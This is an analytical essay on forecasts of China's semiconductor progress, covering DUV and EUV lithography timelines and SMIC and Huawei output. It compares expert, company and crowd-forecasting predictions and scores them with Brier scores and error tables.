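On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. ASML's shares fell more than 8% that day. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Her source said the machine was expected to need more testing and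 was far from matching ASML's.

Potkin expected deliveries to SMIC and two other chipmakers during 2026, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five machines. In both accounts, the machines were going to factories for testing, not for volume production.

"Mass production" overstates an output of five machines, when ASML ships about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Tom's Hardware reports that many of the Chinese machines' critical parts come from Japan, and that late deliveries of those parts limited output in 2026. This supports Kleinhans's point about suppliers, although importing parts let Chinese engineers do without some of the missing breakthroughs.

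### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme has advanced further than many analysts expected, but it has not produced a chip. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype, completed in Shenzhen in early 2025, that generates EUV light and fills nearly an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it with parts from old ASML machines and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

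Generating the light is one of several obstacles to EUV chipmaking in China. Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese team converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Another team produces around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. China also lacks mirrors as precise as those from Germany's Carl Zeiss. It would also need EUV masks with almost no defects and a suitable photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist even for DUV.

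Triolo was cautious about the Reuters account. His contacts had seen no independent proof that the prototype makes EUV light, but some believed it had existed for almost two years and that engineers were already combining it with other Chinese equipment. He thought that in the best case, Huawei's network could make small numbers of advanced chips with EUV in 2027. For 2029–2030 he sketched three scenarios: EUV is not ready, it is ready for pilot lines, or it slips well beyond 2030. These cover nearly every possible outcome, so nobody can score them for accuracy.

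### A forecast from ASML's history

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project published the most explicit forecast of when China will replace ASML's machines. Earlier efforts, such as RAND's forecasting questions and CSET's 2021 expert survey, either gave little reasoning or used vague wording. The AI Futures Project started from how long the same work took elsewhere:

$$T_{\text{China}} = S_{\text{China}} + (E_{\text{ASML}} - S_{\text{ASML}})$$

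S is the year each side started or reached a comparable stage, E is the year ASML's technology reached the milestone, and T is the forecast year for China. The milestones are large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

The AI Futures Project chose starting points in two ways. For the industry method, it compared when whole development efforts began, and for the product method, it matched China's latest machine to an old ASML machine. Each method gives an early and a late date.

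| Milestone and method | Chinese starting point | Interval outside China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 2002: SMEE founded | 1988 (first DUV research machine) to 2018 (TSMC's 7 nm): 30 years | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 2011: SMEE's first KrF machine | 1991 (ASML's first KrF machine) to 2018: 27 years | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2025: Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2007 (similar ASML machine) to 2015 (ASML's NXT:1980Di): 8 years | 2033 |
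| DUV, product, late | 2025: Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 2015: Made in China 2025 | 1997 (US-led EUV consortium) to 2020 (TSMC's 5 nm): 23 years | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 2021: Huawei's efforts intensify | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2025: Shenzhen prototype | 2008 (ASML's demonstration machine) to 2020: 12 years | 2037 |
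| EUV, product, late | 2025: Shenzhen prototype | 2006 (ASML's demonstration machine) to 2020: 14 years | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range as its median. Both DUV midpoints are about 2035. The EUV midpoints are 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method. These dates are starting points for a forecast, before adjusting for differences between China and ASML.

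One of the DUV dates, 2033, is for an easier milestone than the others. It is based on the year when ASML brought out a machine capable of 7 nm, not the year when TSMC used such machines for commercial production. Under the stricter definition, the product method's only date is 2036.

The same dates allow a test on a milestone that China has already reached. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 16 years after the first DUV research machine and 13 years after its own first KrF model. Adding those intervals to 2002 and 2011 predicts a first Chinese immersion machine between 2018 and 2024. SMIC received one in 2025. The prediction would have been one to seven years too early, which is some evidence that the method doesn't underestimate China. But this is only one case, and the machine came from a different company than the one the method follows.

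Matching the Shenzhen prototype to an ASML machine one year older moves the forecast one year later. ASML told Reuters that its first working EUV prototype dates from 2001 and that its technology produced the first commercial chips in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype resembles the 2001 machine rather than the ones from 2006 to 2008, the same 18-year gap, counted from 2025, would put its first commercial chips in 2043.

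A base rate from ASML alone also has a selection problem, because Nikon and Canon tried to develop EUV and never succeeded commercially. ASML's history shows how long EUV took the only company that succeeded, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of failure.

But China does not have to repeat ASML's mistakes. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers could start with tin. They can hire former ASML staff, steal secrets, take apart imported DUV machines, and use AI to write software and run simulations. The state is also willing to pay for development that no private supplier would finance.

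Other differences point to a later date. ASML refined its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which were more experienced than SMIC is now. Its suppliers, such as Zeiss, already led the world in their fields. Export controls on other equipment may also leave China without the advanced production lines it would need to test an EUV machine.

### Shorter forecasts

Some experts expected faster progress. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The AI Futures Project objects that ASML had "pre-commercial" EUV machines from 2006 to 2019. The Shenzhen prototype might already count as one. Patel's DUV forecast is stricter in one respect, because a fully domestic machine could not contain the Japanese parts that Aishengna uses. But the forecast does not require commercial production or the ability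 to make 7 nm chips.

UBS expected high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031), according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS was predicting when China would build many of these machines, while the AI Futures Project's forecast, which looks much slower, was for when they would make 7 nm chips at scale. ASML took about five years to go from its first immersion machine in 2004 to the NXT:1950i, so the slow end of UBS's range matches ASML's pace for a machine of that class.

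If UBS is right that China stands where ASML stood in 2004, the AI Futures Project's method gives later dates than the group published. ASML built the NXT:1980Di 11 years after 2004, and TSMC was using such machines for 7 nm production after 14 years. If China took as long from 2026, it would reach those points in 2037 and 2040.

Forecasters disagree less about EUV. UBS thought a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, had said the same in April about a machine for high-volume manufacturing, though he thought a one-off demonstration possible (The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026)).

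Headlines can overstate such forecasts. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) quotes the engineering professor Kwon Seok-joon as saying only that a “Chinese ASML” could emerge within a decade.

### Does the July report contradict the method?

The AI Futures Project's forecast gave the mid-2030s as its central estimate and 2032 as its earliest date. The news of Aishengna's machines came about a month later, and some coverage treated it as a refutation. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) mistook the central estimate for the earliest date and presented the first deliveries as an embarrassment for analysts who "wrote off" China. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) erred in the other direction, with a headline that a viable 7 nm-capable machine was expected by 2038, the latest date in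 the DUV range.

The report is about a few 28 nm-class machines that went into testing in 2026, while the forecast is about 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial use. The AI Futures Project had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan to start mass production in 2027 and expected the resulting machine to resemble the NXT:1950i.

The July report justifies moving the product method's estimate a year earlier, to 2032–2035. If China was making a machine like the NXT:1950i in 2026, it was where ASML had been in 2009. ASML's machines were capable of 7 nm six years after that, and TSMC was using them for commercial 7 nm production after nine years.

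The method assumes that a Chinese machine must satisfy a commercial chipmaker, as ASML's had to satisfy TSMC, but China may not need a machine that good. If Beijing accepts high costs, as it did for SMIC's first 7 nm chips, some 7 nm production on Chinese machines could begin well before 2032. SMIC could also print the coarser layers of a 7 nm chip on Chinese machines and save its ASML machines for the finest layers. That would raise output without meeting the AI Futures Project's definition.

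If Aishengna builds all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027, they could add substantially to China's 7 nm output even if they are slow. If each made a quarter of the 2.4 million exposures a year that the American Enterprise Institute calculates for an ASML machine, and each wafer needed 80 exposures, together they could print about 15,600 wafers a month, compared with under 20,000 for all of China if Nikkei Asia's figure is right. This assumes that the machines align exposures well enough for 7 nm, and Aishengna has published no figures for either alignment or speed.

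### How the forecasts stand

The table gives signed errors in months. Where China was early, they count from the beginning of the predicted period.

| Forecast | Claim | Signed error by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese roadmap, 2015 | 14 nm mass production by 2020 | 0, with foreign machines |
| Chinese roadmap, 2015 (dated by Allen) | Immersion machines by 2025 | 0 for a machine in testing; about +7 for the start of production |
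| SMEE, June 2020 | Immersion machine delivered in 2021 or 2022 | About +30 to +33 for any Chinese machine; at least +47 for SMEE's own |
| SMEE, August 2023 | The same machine by the end of 2023 | About +18 to +21 for any Chinese machine; at least +35 for SMEE's own |
| Triolo, 2023 | No near-commercial, all-Chinese EUV machine for at least four to five years | Open |
| Triolo, February 2026 | Mass production of Chinese DUV machines in mid-to-late 2027 | About −11 if five machines count; otherwise open |
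| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV and pre-commercial EUV by 2030 | Open |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable DUV in 2032–2038; EUV in 2037–2044 | Open |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume immersion DUV in 2028–2031; no EUV within a decade | Open |

Triolo's 2026 forecast is the only one here that could have a negative error, and only if five machines count as mass production. He described the milestone as the first Chinese immersion machines entering production lines, and the machines still have to pass their tests to meet that description.

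## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Few of the forecasters discussed so far said how confident they were, but forecasting tournaments require participants to give a probability for each possible answer to a question with fixed rules. The organiser then combines these probabilities into a crowd forecast. Prediction markets derive similar probabilities from the prices of bets. Several such platforms have run questions about Chinese chips since 2020, though some questions attracted only a handful of people.

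### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 37% chance is neither right nor wrong when it fails to happen. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from the outcome:

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of possible answers, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if answer i came true and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, 100% on a wrong answer, scores 2.

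In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports of semiconductor chips* (2020), for example, 59 people forecast China's chip imports for 2021. Their combined forecast gave 4% to a value below $260 billion, 16% to $260–300 billion, 46% to $300–340 billion, 27% to $340–380 billion and 8% to anything higher. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.) Imports exceeded $380 billion, so the score is

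$$0.04^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.46^2 + 0.27^2 + (0.08 - 1)^2 = 1.16$$

The crowd scored worse than the 0.80 that someone who knew nothing would have got by putting 20% on each answer. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Some platforms count only the "yes" answer, which halves every yes-or-no score.

Under this formula, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports the probability p, the expected score is 2[0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.7. But the formula gives no credit for near misses. The 27% that the crowd put on $340–380 billion, the bracket next to the correct one, hurt the crowd's score as much as 27% on the lowest bracket would have.

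### The RAND archive

The imports question comes from a project that began as Foretell, a crowd-forecasting pilot run by Georgetown's CSET. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes Foretell's aim as predicting how technology and security would change over five years. Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, under the American research institute RAND. The initiative has since ended, but its questions are archived.

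The table scores the last crowd forecast before each question closed. The final column gives the score for equal probabilities on every answer.

| Question | Forecasters | Outcome | Crowd's probability for that outcome | Brier score | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chip imports in 2021 | 59 | More than $380 billion | 8% | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| China's chip imports in 2022 | 70 | More than $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
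| SMIC's revenue share from 28 nm and smaller, second half of 2021 | 30 | 15.11% | 18% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| SMEE lists a new lithography machine in 2022 | 60 | No | 97% | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The crowd underestimated imports in both years. Forecasting for 2021 closed that March, when most of the year was still unknown. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's follow-up question (2021) stayed open until the end of 2022, yet the crowd thought $380–410 billion slightly more likely than the correct answer. These errors are weak evidence about the controls, because China's import bill rises when it cannot make its own chips, but also when chip prices rise or its factories assemble more phones for export.

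The share of SMIC's revenue that comes from chips of 28 nm or smaller is more relevant to export controls. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips or smaller change* (2021), the crowd gave a 67% chance that this share would be below 15%, and rated 12–15% the most likely bracket. The actual share was about a tenth of a percentage point above that bracket, so the forecast was better than its score suggests.

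The problem is that the question grouped 28 nm chips, which SMIC had been making since 2015, with everything newer. SMIC may have begun selling 7 nm chips in the half-year that the crowd was forecasting, but the revenue share would have looked much the same if it hadn't. The question also attracted only 46 forecasts, against an average of 234 for the platform's older questions.

The easiest question in the table got the best score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022) closed on 1 November, when SMEE had only two months left to add a machine to its website. By then SMEE had missed its promised date for a 28 nm machine, so a forecast of 3% was sensible. But a website is a poor guide to what a company has built. SMEE had announced the delivery of a new machine for chip packaging in 2021 and still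 had not listed it by March 2022.

A good score can also depend on where the deadline falls. In 2020, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would put SMIC on the Entity List by October. The crowd gave it an 18% chance, and the deadline passed without a listing, so the forecast scored 0.06. BIS listed the company in December.

### RAND's experts and its crowd

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's most relevant test began on 22 October 2024 with two questions on lithography. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for producing an immersion machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a deadline of 1 January 2030 and a threshold of 90 wafers an hour. Both thresholds were roughly half the speed of ASML's latest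 model, and machines built only for research, prototyping or demonstration did not count.

RAND wanted to know how China might come to make its own equipment. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped develop the questions, planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts, according to an interview published by the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasting closed after less than six weeks. RAND was interested in a longer period than the tournament covered, so it did not score participants, which gave them less reason than usual to answer carefully.

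The crowd ended at 37% for the immersion machine and 45% for the EUV machine. On the public evidence, China missed the deadline for the immersion machine, because production began only in 2026. Counting this as a "no" gives the crowd a score of 0.27. It would have had a better score, 0.13, if it had stayed at the 25% that the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) recorded in early November.

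RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members make estimates, consider one another's reasoning and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the panel and the crowd named similar factors, but the panel was slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had. RAND recommended continued data collection and training for forecasters.

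"Slightly more accurate" can't mean much here, because only the immersion deadline had passed by May 2026. When a single question resolves "no", the group that gave the lower probability automatically scores better, so the panel would have scored better with any forecast below 37%.

Suppose it had said 25%. That forecast gave the actual outcome a 75% chance, while the crowd gave it 63%, so the result favours the panel by 0.75/0.63, or about 1.2 to 1. Even if 25% were exactly right for a whole series of similar, independent questions, each would add on average only

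$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.63} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.37} \approx 0.033$$

to the logarithm of the odds. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in the panel's favour would take about 70 questions (ln 10 / 0.033).

RAND's EUV forecast has not yet resolved, but it looks high. The AI Futures Project's earliest date for large-scale commercial use is 2037, and UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade. RAND's criterion is easier to meet than the AI Futures Project's, because it requires a machine fast enough for a factory but doesn't require that a factory use it. It also sets no standard for how accurately the machine aligns exposures or how many of its parts are Chinese. These differences explain part of the disagreement, but RAND's forecast still looks high because China's only known EUV prototype has not yet made a chip.

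### Expert surveys without a clear event

CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts in 2021 about when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The AI Futures Project criticises this wording as vague. The answers would be hard to score, because the industry might count as competitive once SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, sold older types of machine abroad, or only once it won immersion-machine customers from ASML.

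The same survey was more useful on what was holding China back. The experts rated skilled people as the most important missing input for making chip equipment, about as important as the combination of investment, access to blueprints and access to existing machines to examine. Four years later, people in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Seven experts are too few for a reliable average, but they seem to have been right about the importance of skilled people.

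The Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked them whether they agreed that the controls would contribute substantially to US dominance in chips over the next ten years. It asked separately whether the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry, and it weighted each answer by the expert's confidence. An economist can consistently agree with both statements. The answers are not probabilities, so they cannot be given a Brier score even after the ten years are up.

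### Metaculus

The largest set of questions about Chinese chips is Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament that opened on 6 December 2023 and added a second round in January 2024. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy developed the questions to support the institute's research. Many will not resolve until 2030 or 2033, so for now the changes in the crowd's forecasts are more informative than its score.

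The table compares odds from 2025 with those in a June 2026 copy of the Metaculus page *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV photolithography*, which also lists related questions. The 2025 odds on lithography are also from Metaculus. Brackets show the number of forecasters.

| Question | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made immersion machine in volume production before 2028 | 80% (25) | 37% (37) |
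| Chinese process with more than 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027 | 75% (25) | 21% (44) |
| Volume production in China at 5 nm or below before 2030 | 99% (38) | 85% (49) |
| The same at 3 nm or below | 91% (38) | 75% (49) |
| The same at 2 nm or below | 50% (38) | 44% (49) |
| Volume production with EUV in China before 2033 | 90% (35) | 87% (51) |
| Median date for Chinese manufacture of EUV equipment | June 2027 (28) | May 2027 (33) |

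The crowd became much more doubtful about the nearer milestones. Its forecast for immersion machines fell to 37% about a month before news that a Shanghai company had started making them, although those machines were still going into tests. The drop in the density forecast was better founded, because teardowns had by then put SMIC's N+3 process at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, well short of 150 million.

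Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater than 150M transistors* (2023) is one of the best questions in the set because it avoids the label "5 nm". If it resolves as "no" on 1 January 2027, the forecast of 75% will score 1.13 and the later 21% will score 0.09. The resolution could still be disputed, because Huawei's own figures for transistor density start at 155 million for 2025 and its newest phone processor stacks one die on another. The answer could depend on whose count Metaculus accepts and whether it counts both layers.

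The forecasts for EUV hardly changed and are difficult to reconcile with the others. The crowd's median date for Chinese EUV equipment is in the first half of 2027, yet the crowd gives only a 37% chance that the much simpler immersion machines will be in volume production by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project points to the wording of the EUV question, which requires a "fully functional" machine, because a single prototype might meet that requirement many years before a commercial model exists.

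The wording of the questions doesn't fully explain the crowd's forecasts. The crowd gives a 90% chance that a Chinese company will market an EUV machine by 2033 and an 87% chance that a Chinese factory will be using EUV in volume production before then. These forecasts leave almost no chance that a Chinese machine will be on sale but not yet ready for factory use, a stage that lasted 13 years for ASML. Chinese factories could start volume production sooner by importing ASML's machines if the export controls ended, but the 87% forecast would then be partly a prediction about politics.

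Participation is low even in this tournament. Eight people answered *How many 8"-equivalent wafers will SMIC ship in each quarter of 2024?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), although anyone could check the outcome in SMIC's accounts. With so few forecasters, two or three newcomers can noticeably change the crowd's forecast.

One of the tournament's more political questions, Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), asked about AI chips from the United States or its allies and has already resolved "yes". The crowd of 29 forecasters had put the probability at 50%, for a Brier score of 0.5. Its Metaculus baseline score, which is negative when a crowd does worse than chance, was −11.3. The outcome depended on what the US and Chinese governments would permit, so the poor score is weak evidence of how well the same people judge Chinese manufacturing.

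### Manifold

Manifold is a site where users bet play money on questions that other users write. Its traders were right to doubt the reports that SMIC would be mass-producing 5 nm chips by the end of 2024. Manifold's *China produces 3nm chips before 2027?* lists a related market that gave a 9% chance that a Chinese company would make and release a chip at 5 nm or below by that date. No such chip is known to have appeared. That forecast scores 0.02, as does the forecast of an 11% chance that SMIC would reach 3 nm before 2026.

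Traders did much worse on AI accelerators. Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100* stood at 86% in April 2025, with about 13 traders. The market required a Chinese company to make an official, verifiable announcement by the end of the year of a chip with "similar capability" to the H100. By December the odds had fallen to 50%, according to a later copy of Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU*.

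The person who wrote the question then indicated on 20 December that a Huawei announcement would settle it as "yes", but it resolved on Manifold as "no" on 2 January. The April forecast scores 1.48 with a "no" and would have scored 0.04 with a "yes". Either answer was defensible, because Huawei's 910C had about 79% of the H100's 16-bit speed and nobody had defined "similar".

A later Manifold market, *Will any China-domestic AI chip reach ≥80% of NVIDIA H100 perf*, was an attempt to fix this. It required at least 80% of the H100's effective performance on a public benchmark by the end of 2026. The question was better, but only two people had traded on it when it stood at 14%, so that figure was hardly a crowd forecast.

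### What the questions left out

Question writers tend to ask about things that a public source will settle, such as customs data, company accounts or a product page, which is why the archive has clear results for China's import bill and SMEE's website. There is no such source for SMIC's yield, which determined what the company could afford to make, so a question about it might never resolve.

Some gaps in the questions above are harder to justify. None covers China's supply of HBM or the number of accelerators Huawei would make, although research firms publish estimates of both. The questions also don't cover Huawei's access to TSMC dies, which went into most of its accelerators in 2024 and 2025.

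The nearest forecasting question is one on Metaculus about whether a Chinese company would make a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027. Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* repeats the criterion, which is an order of more than 20,000 chips both designed and fabricated in China. The fabrication requirement usefully excludes chips with TSMC dies. DeepSeek's planned purchase of at least 160,000 of Huawei's SMIC-made accelerators would easily qualify once ordered, and the Metaculus forecast had reached 99%. But the 20,000-chip threshold is too low to help settle the 2025 disagreement among officials and analysts over whether Huawei would make 200,000 or 800,000 accelerators that year.

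## Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

Whether forecasters expect Chinese progress too early or too late might depend on the milestone. A first working chip requires only one success, so outsiders who think about profitable production might expect it later than it arrives. Denser chips, large volumes and domestic tools require many things to go right at once, so outsiders impressed by the first chip might expect those too early.

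The table lists the forecasts discussed so far, and a few new ones, to test this hypothesis. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) gave the 7 nm limit that Khan repeated a year later and called China's prospects of a fully domestic equipment industry "bleak". The consultancy Analysys Mason expected China to start up its first home-grown 28 nm lithography machine in 2021. In late 2024, Triolo estimated in *American Affairs* that capacity for Ascend chips had reached roughly 1 million a year. He added that some industry sources thought trial production with Chinese EUV machines was possible in 2025.

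Errors are in months, counted from the end of the predicted period if China was late and from its beginning if China was early. "Too low" means China did more than the forecaster expected.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Milestone level | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's Liang, February 2020 | Limited N+1 production in late 2020 | Product on sale | 7 nm mining chip on sale between July 2021 and July 2022 | +7 to +19 |
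| TrendForce, December 2020 | N+1 mass production in 2021 | Product on sale | As above | 0 to +7 |
| TrendForce, December 2020 | N+2 mass production in 2022 | Product on sale | Phone in August 2023 | +8 |
| Triolo, early 2021 | Frozen near 14 nm without EUV | Product on sale | 7 nm without EUV | Too low; no date |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 86% chance of an H100-class Chinese chip in 2025 | First working chip | Resolved "no" | Brier score 1.48 |
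| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | No further than 7 nm without EUV | Next node | N+3 phone in late 2025 | Too low by label, right by density; no date |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 | Next node | As above | 0 by label; open by density |
| Financial Times, February 2024 | 5 nm mass production by the end of 2024 | Next node | As above | +11 by label; at least +23 by density |
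| TrendForce, December 2022 | YMTC could leave the 3D NAND market by 2024 | Volume | Third-largest supplier by shipments in 2026 | Too low |
| Chinese media, early 2024 | 400,000–500,000 Ascends in 2024 | Volume | About 507,000, many with TSMC dies | About right |
| Triolo in American Affairs, late 2024 | Capacity for 1 million Ascends a year | Volume | About 812,000 in 2025, fewer than 400,000 with SMIC dies | Too high |
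| Mizuho, May 2025 | 700,000 Ascends in 2025 | Volume | As above | Slightly too low |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Volume | As above | Too low |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 1 million | Volume | As above | Slightly too high |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Volume | As above | About right |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 (median case) | Volume | As above | Too low |
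| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | At least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 | Volume | Under 20,000, by Nikkei Asia's figure | Too high |
| Beijing's roadmap, 2015 | Immersion machines by 2025 | Domestic tools | First one in testing in summer 2025 | 0 |
| SMEE, June 2020 | Immersion machine in 2021 or 2022 | Domestic tools | As above | +30 to +33 |
| Analysys Mason, 2021 | The same machine by the end of 2021 | Domestic tools | As above | +42 to +45 |
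| SMEE, August 2023 | The same machine by the end of 2023 | Domestic tools | As above | +18 to +21 |
| Sources cited in American Affairs, late 2024 | EUV trial production in 2025 | Domestic tools | No known chip by December 2026 | At least +11 |
| RAND's crowd, late 2024 | 37% chance of a factory-speed immersion machine before 2026 | Domestic tools | No known machine by the deadline | Brier score 0.27 |
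| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | No fully domestic equipment industry in the foreseeable future | Domestic tools | Still none | Right so far; no date |
| Huawei, September 2025 | Ascend 960DT in late 2027 | Product on sale | Now due three quarters earlier | Open; −9 if the new date holds |
| Triolo, February 2026 | Chinese DUV machines in mass production in mid-to-late 2027 | Domestic tools | Production of five machines for testing under way by July 2026 | Open; about −11 if five count |
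| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable DUV machines in large-scale use in 2032–2038 | Domestic tools | Not due | Open |

### Dates, limits and quantities

Excluding the open forecasts at the end, ten forecasts have an error in months, and China beat none of those dates. The median error is +8 months for the five chip forecasts and about +20 months for the five tool forecasts, using the middle of each range and counting N+3 as 5 nm.

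The first half of the hypothesis therefore fails for forecasters who named a year, because they expected SMIC's first 7 nm chips slightly too early. Their error may have been smaller than this suggests. Asia Times cites a notice of 5 April 2021 in which the American company ComputeNorth announced wider sales of the MinerVa mining machine, which contains SMIC's 7 nm chip. If customers could buy the machine that month, Liang's forecast was off by only about three months.

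The people who underestimated SMIC's technology described a limit instead of giving a date. Liang himself did this in the resignation letter that Zafar reproduces, writing that full development of 5 nm and 3 nm could begin only once an EUV machine arrived. SMIC then developed N+3 without an EUV machine. That proves Liang wrong only if N+3 counts as 5 nm, and the same is true for Khan and Flynn.

Four forecasts of volume were too low, three were too high and two were about right, which contradicts the hypothesis. If only SMIC's dies count, most of the Ascend forecasts become too high. Scoring them this way would be unfair to analysts who were predicting Huawei's total shipments, but the result matters to anyone who used their numbers to judge what Chinese factories could produce.

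The hypothesis fits best for domestic tools, where four of the five forecasts that gave a date were too early. The research firm Bernstein anticipated this difference between tools and chips in September 2024, when it expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and making chips but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials, according to CSIS.

How people made their forecasts explains their errors better than which milestone they were forecasting. Forecasts that relayed a company's plan usually gave dates that were too early. People who studied the obstacles tended to predict limits, and they often underestimated what SMIC could do with imported machines. Their doubts about China building its own machines have held up so far.

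### What forecasters had to gain

SMIC and SMEE had reason to promise early dates, because they had to impress investors, customers and state funders. But in late 2020 Wei Shaojun, a professor and leading industry adviser, warned that enthusiasm for making everything in China was "getting too hot", according to American Affairs.

It is harder to tell which forecasts would serve foreign companies' interests. A high estimate of Huawei's output helped Nvidia argue that the controls did nothing but cost it sales. ASML's chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind, a shorter lag than comparisons of individual machines suggest. Saying that China is far behind would reassure ASML's shareholders but weaken the company's case against export bans.

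US officials' estimates tended to support current policy. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared, the United States said there was no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips at scale, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Commerce Department's low figure in June 2025 suggested that the controls were working. Six months later, a much higher estimate reportedly helped justify selling the H200. The two estimates covered different years and may have come from different officials, so the change does not prove that anyone adjusted the numbers to suit the policy.

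Think-tank researchers often recommend a policy and predict its results in the same paper. Khan and Flynn urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and predicted that this could be decisive. But a forecaster's policy views don't determine whether their estimates will be high or low. Someone who estimates that Chinese output is high can argue that current controls have gaps and should be tightened, or that controls don't work and should be loosened.

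Removing the incentive to exaggerate evidently isn't enough to make forecasts accurate. Investment analysts have clients who lose money on bad forecasts, but TrendForce's forecasts were still slightly too high for SMIC and far too low for YMTC. Forecasting crowds, which had little to gain either way, underestimated China's chip imports, and Manifold's traders were too confident about an H100-class chip.

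### Treating an expensive process as an impossible one

This mistake best explains why forecasters set limits that SMIC later exceeded. In *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, Hutcheson admitted in mid-2022 that he and many others had not believed SMIC's 7 nm process was commercially feasible, even though the company had announced its schedule in early 2020. They doubted it would be profitable, but SMIC had reasons to make the chips that a purely commercial firm would not have.

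Other writers treated the economic doubt as a technical limit. The Asia Times article that cited the early MinerVa notice also called 7 nm "the actual limit of DUV lithography". Wccftech's *Former TSMC, IBM Exec Says Huawei Can Make Even More Advanced 5nm* describes a widespread belief that even 7 nm required EUV, although TSMC had already made 7 nm chips without it.

Forecasters who worried about cost had good reason to expect low yields and small volumes, and both did hold SMIC back. But they were wrong to conclude that SMIC would therefore not make the chips at all.

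### Assuming tight controls

Khan and Flynn estimated that if the United States and its allies strictly controlled the equipment needed to make chips at 45 nm and below, China would lose its capacity to make them as its existing machines gradually wore out. China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

The governments never imposed controls that strict. American suppliers received licences to sell to SMIC, and ASML kept delivering immersion machines. The forecast therefore remains untested. Anyone who repeated its conclusion without the condition about strict controls would have badly underestimated China.

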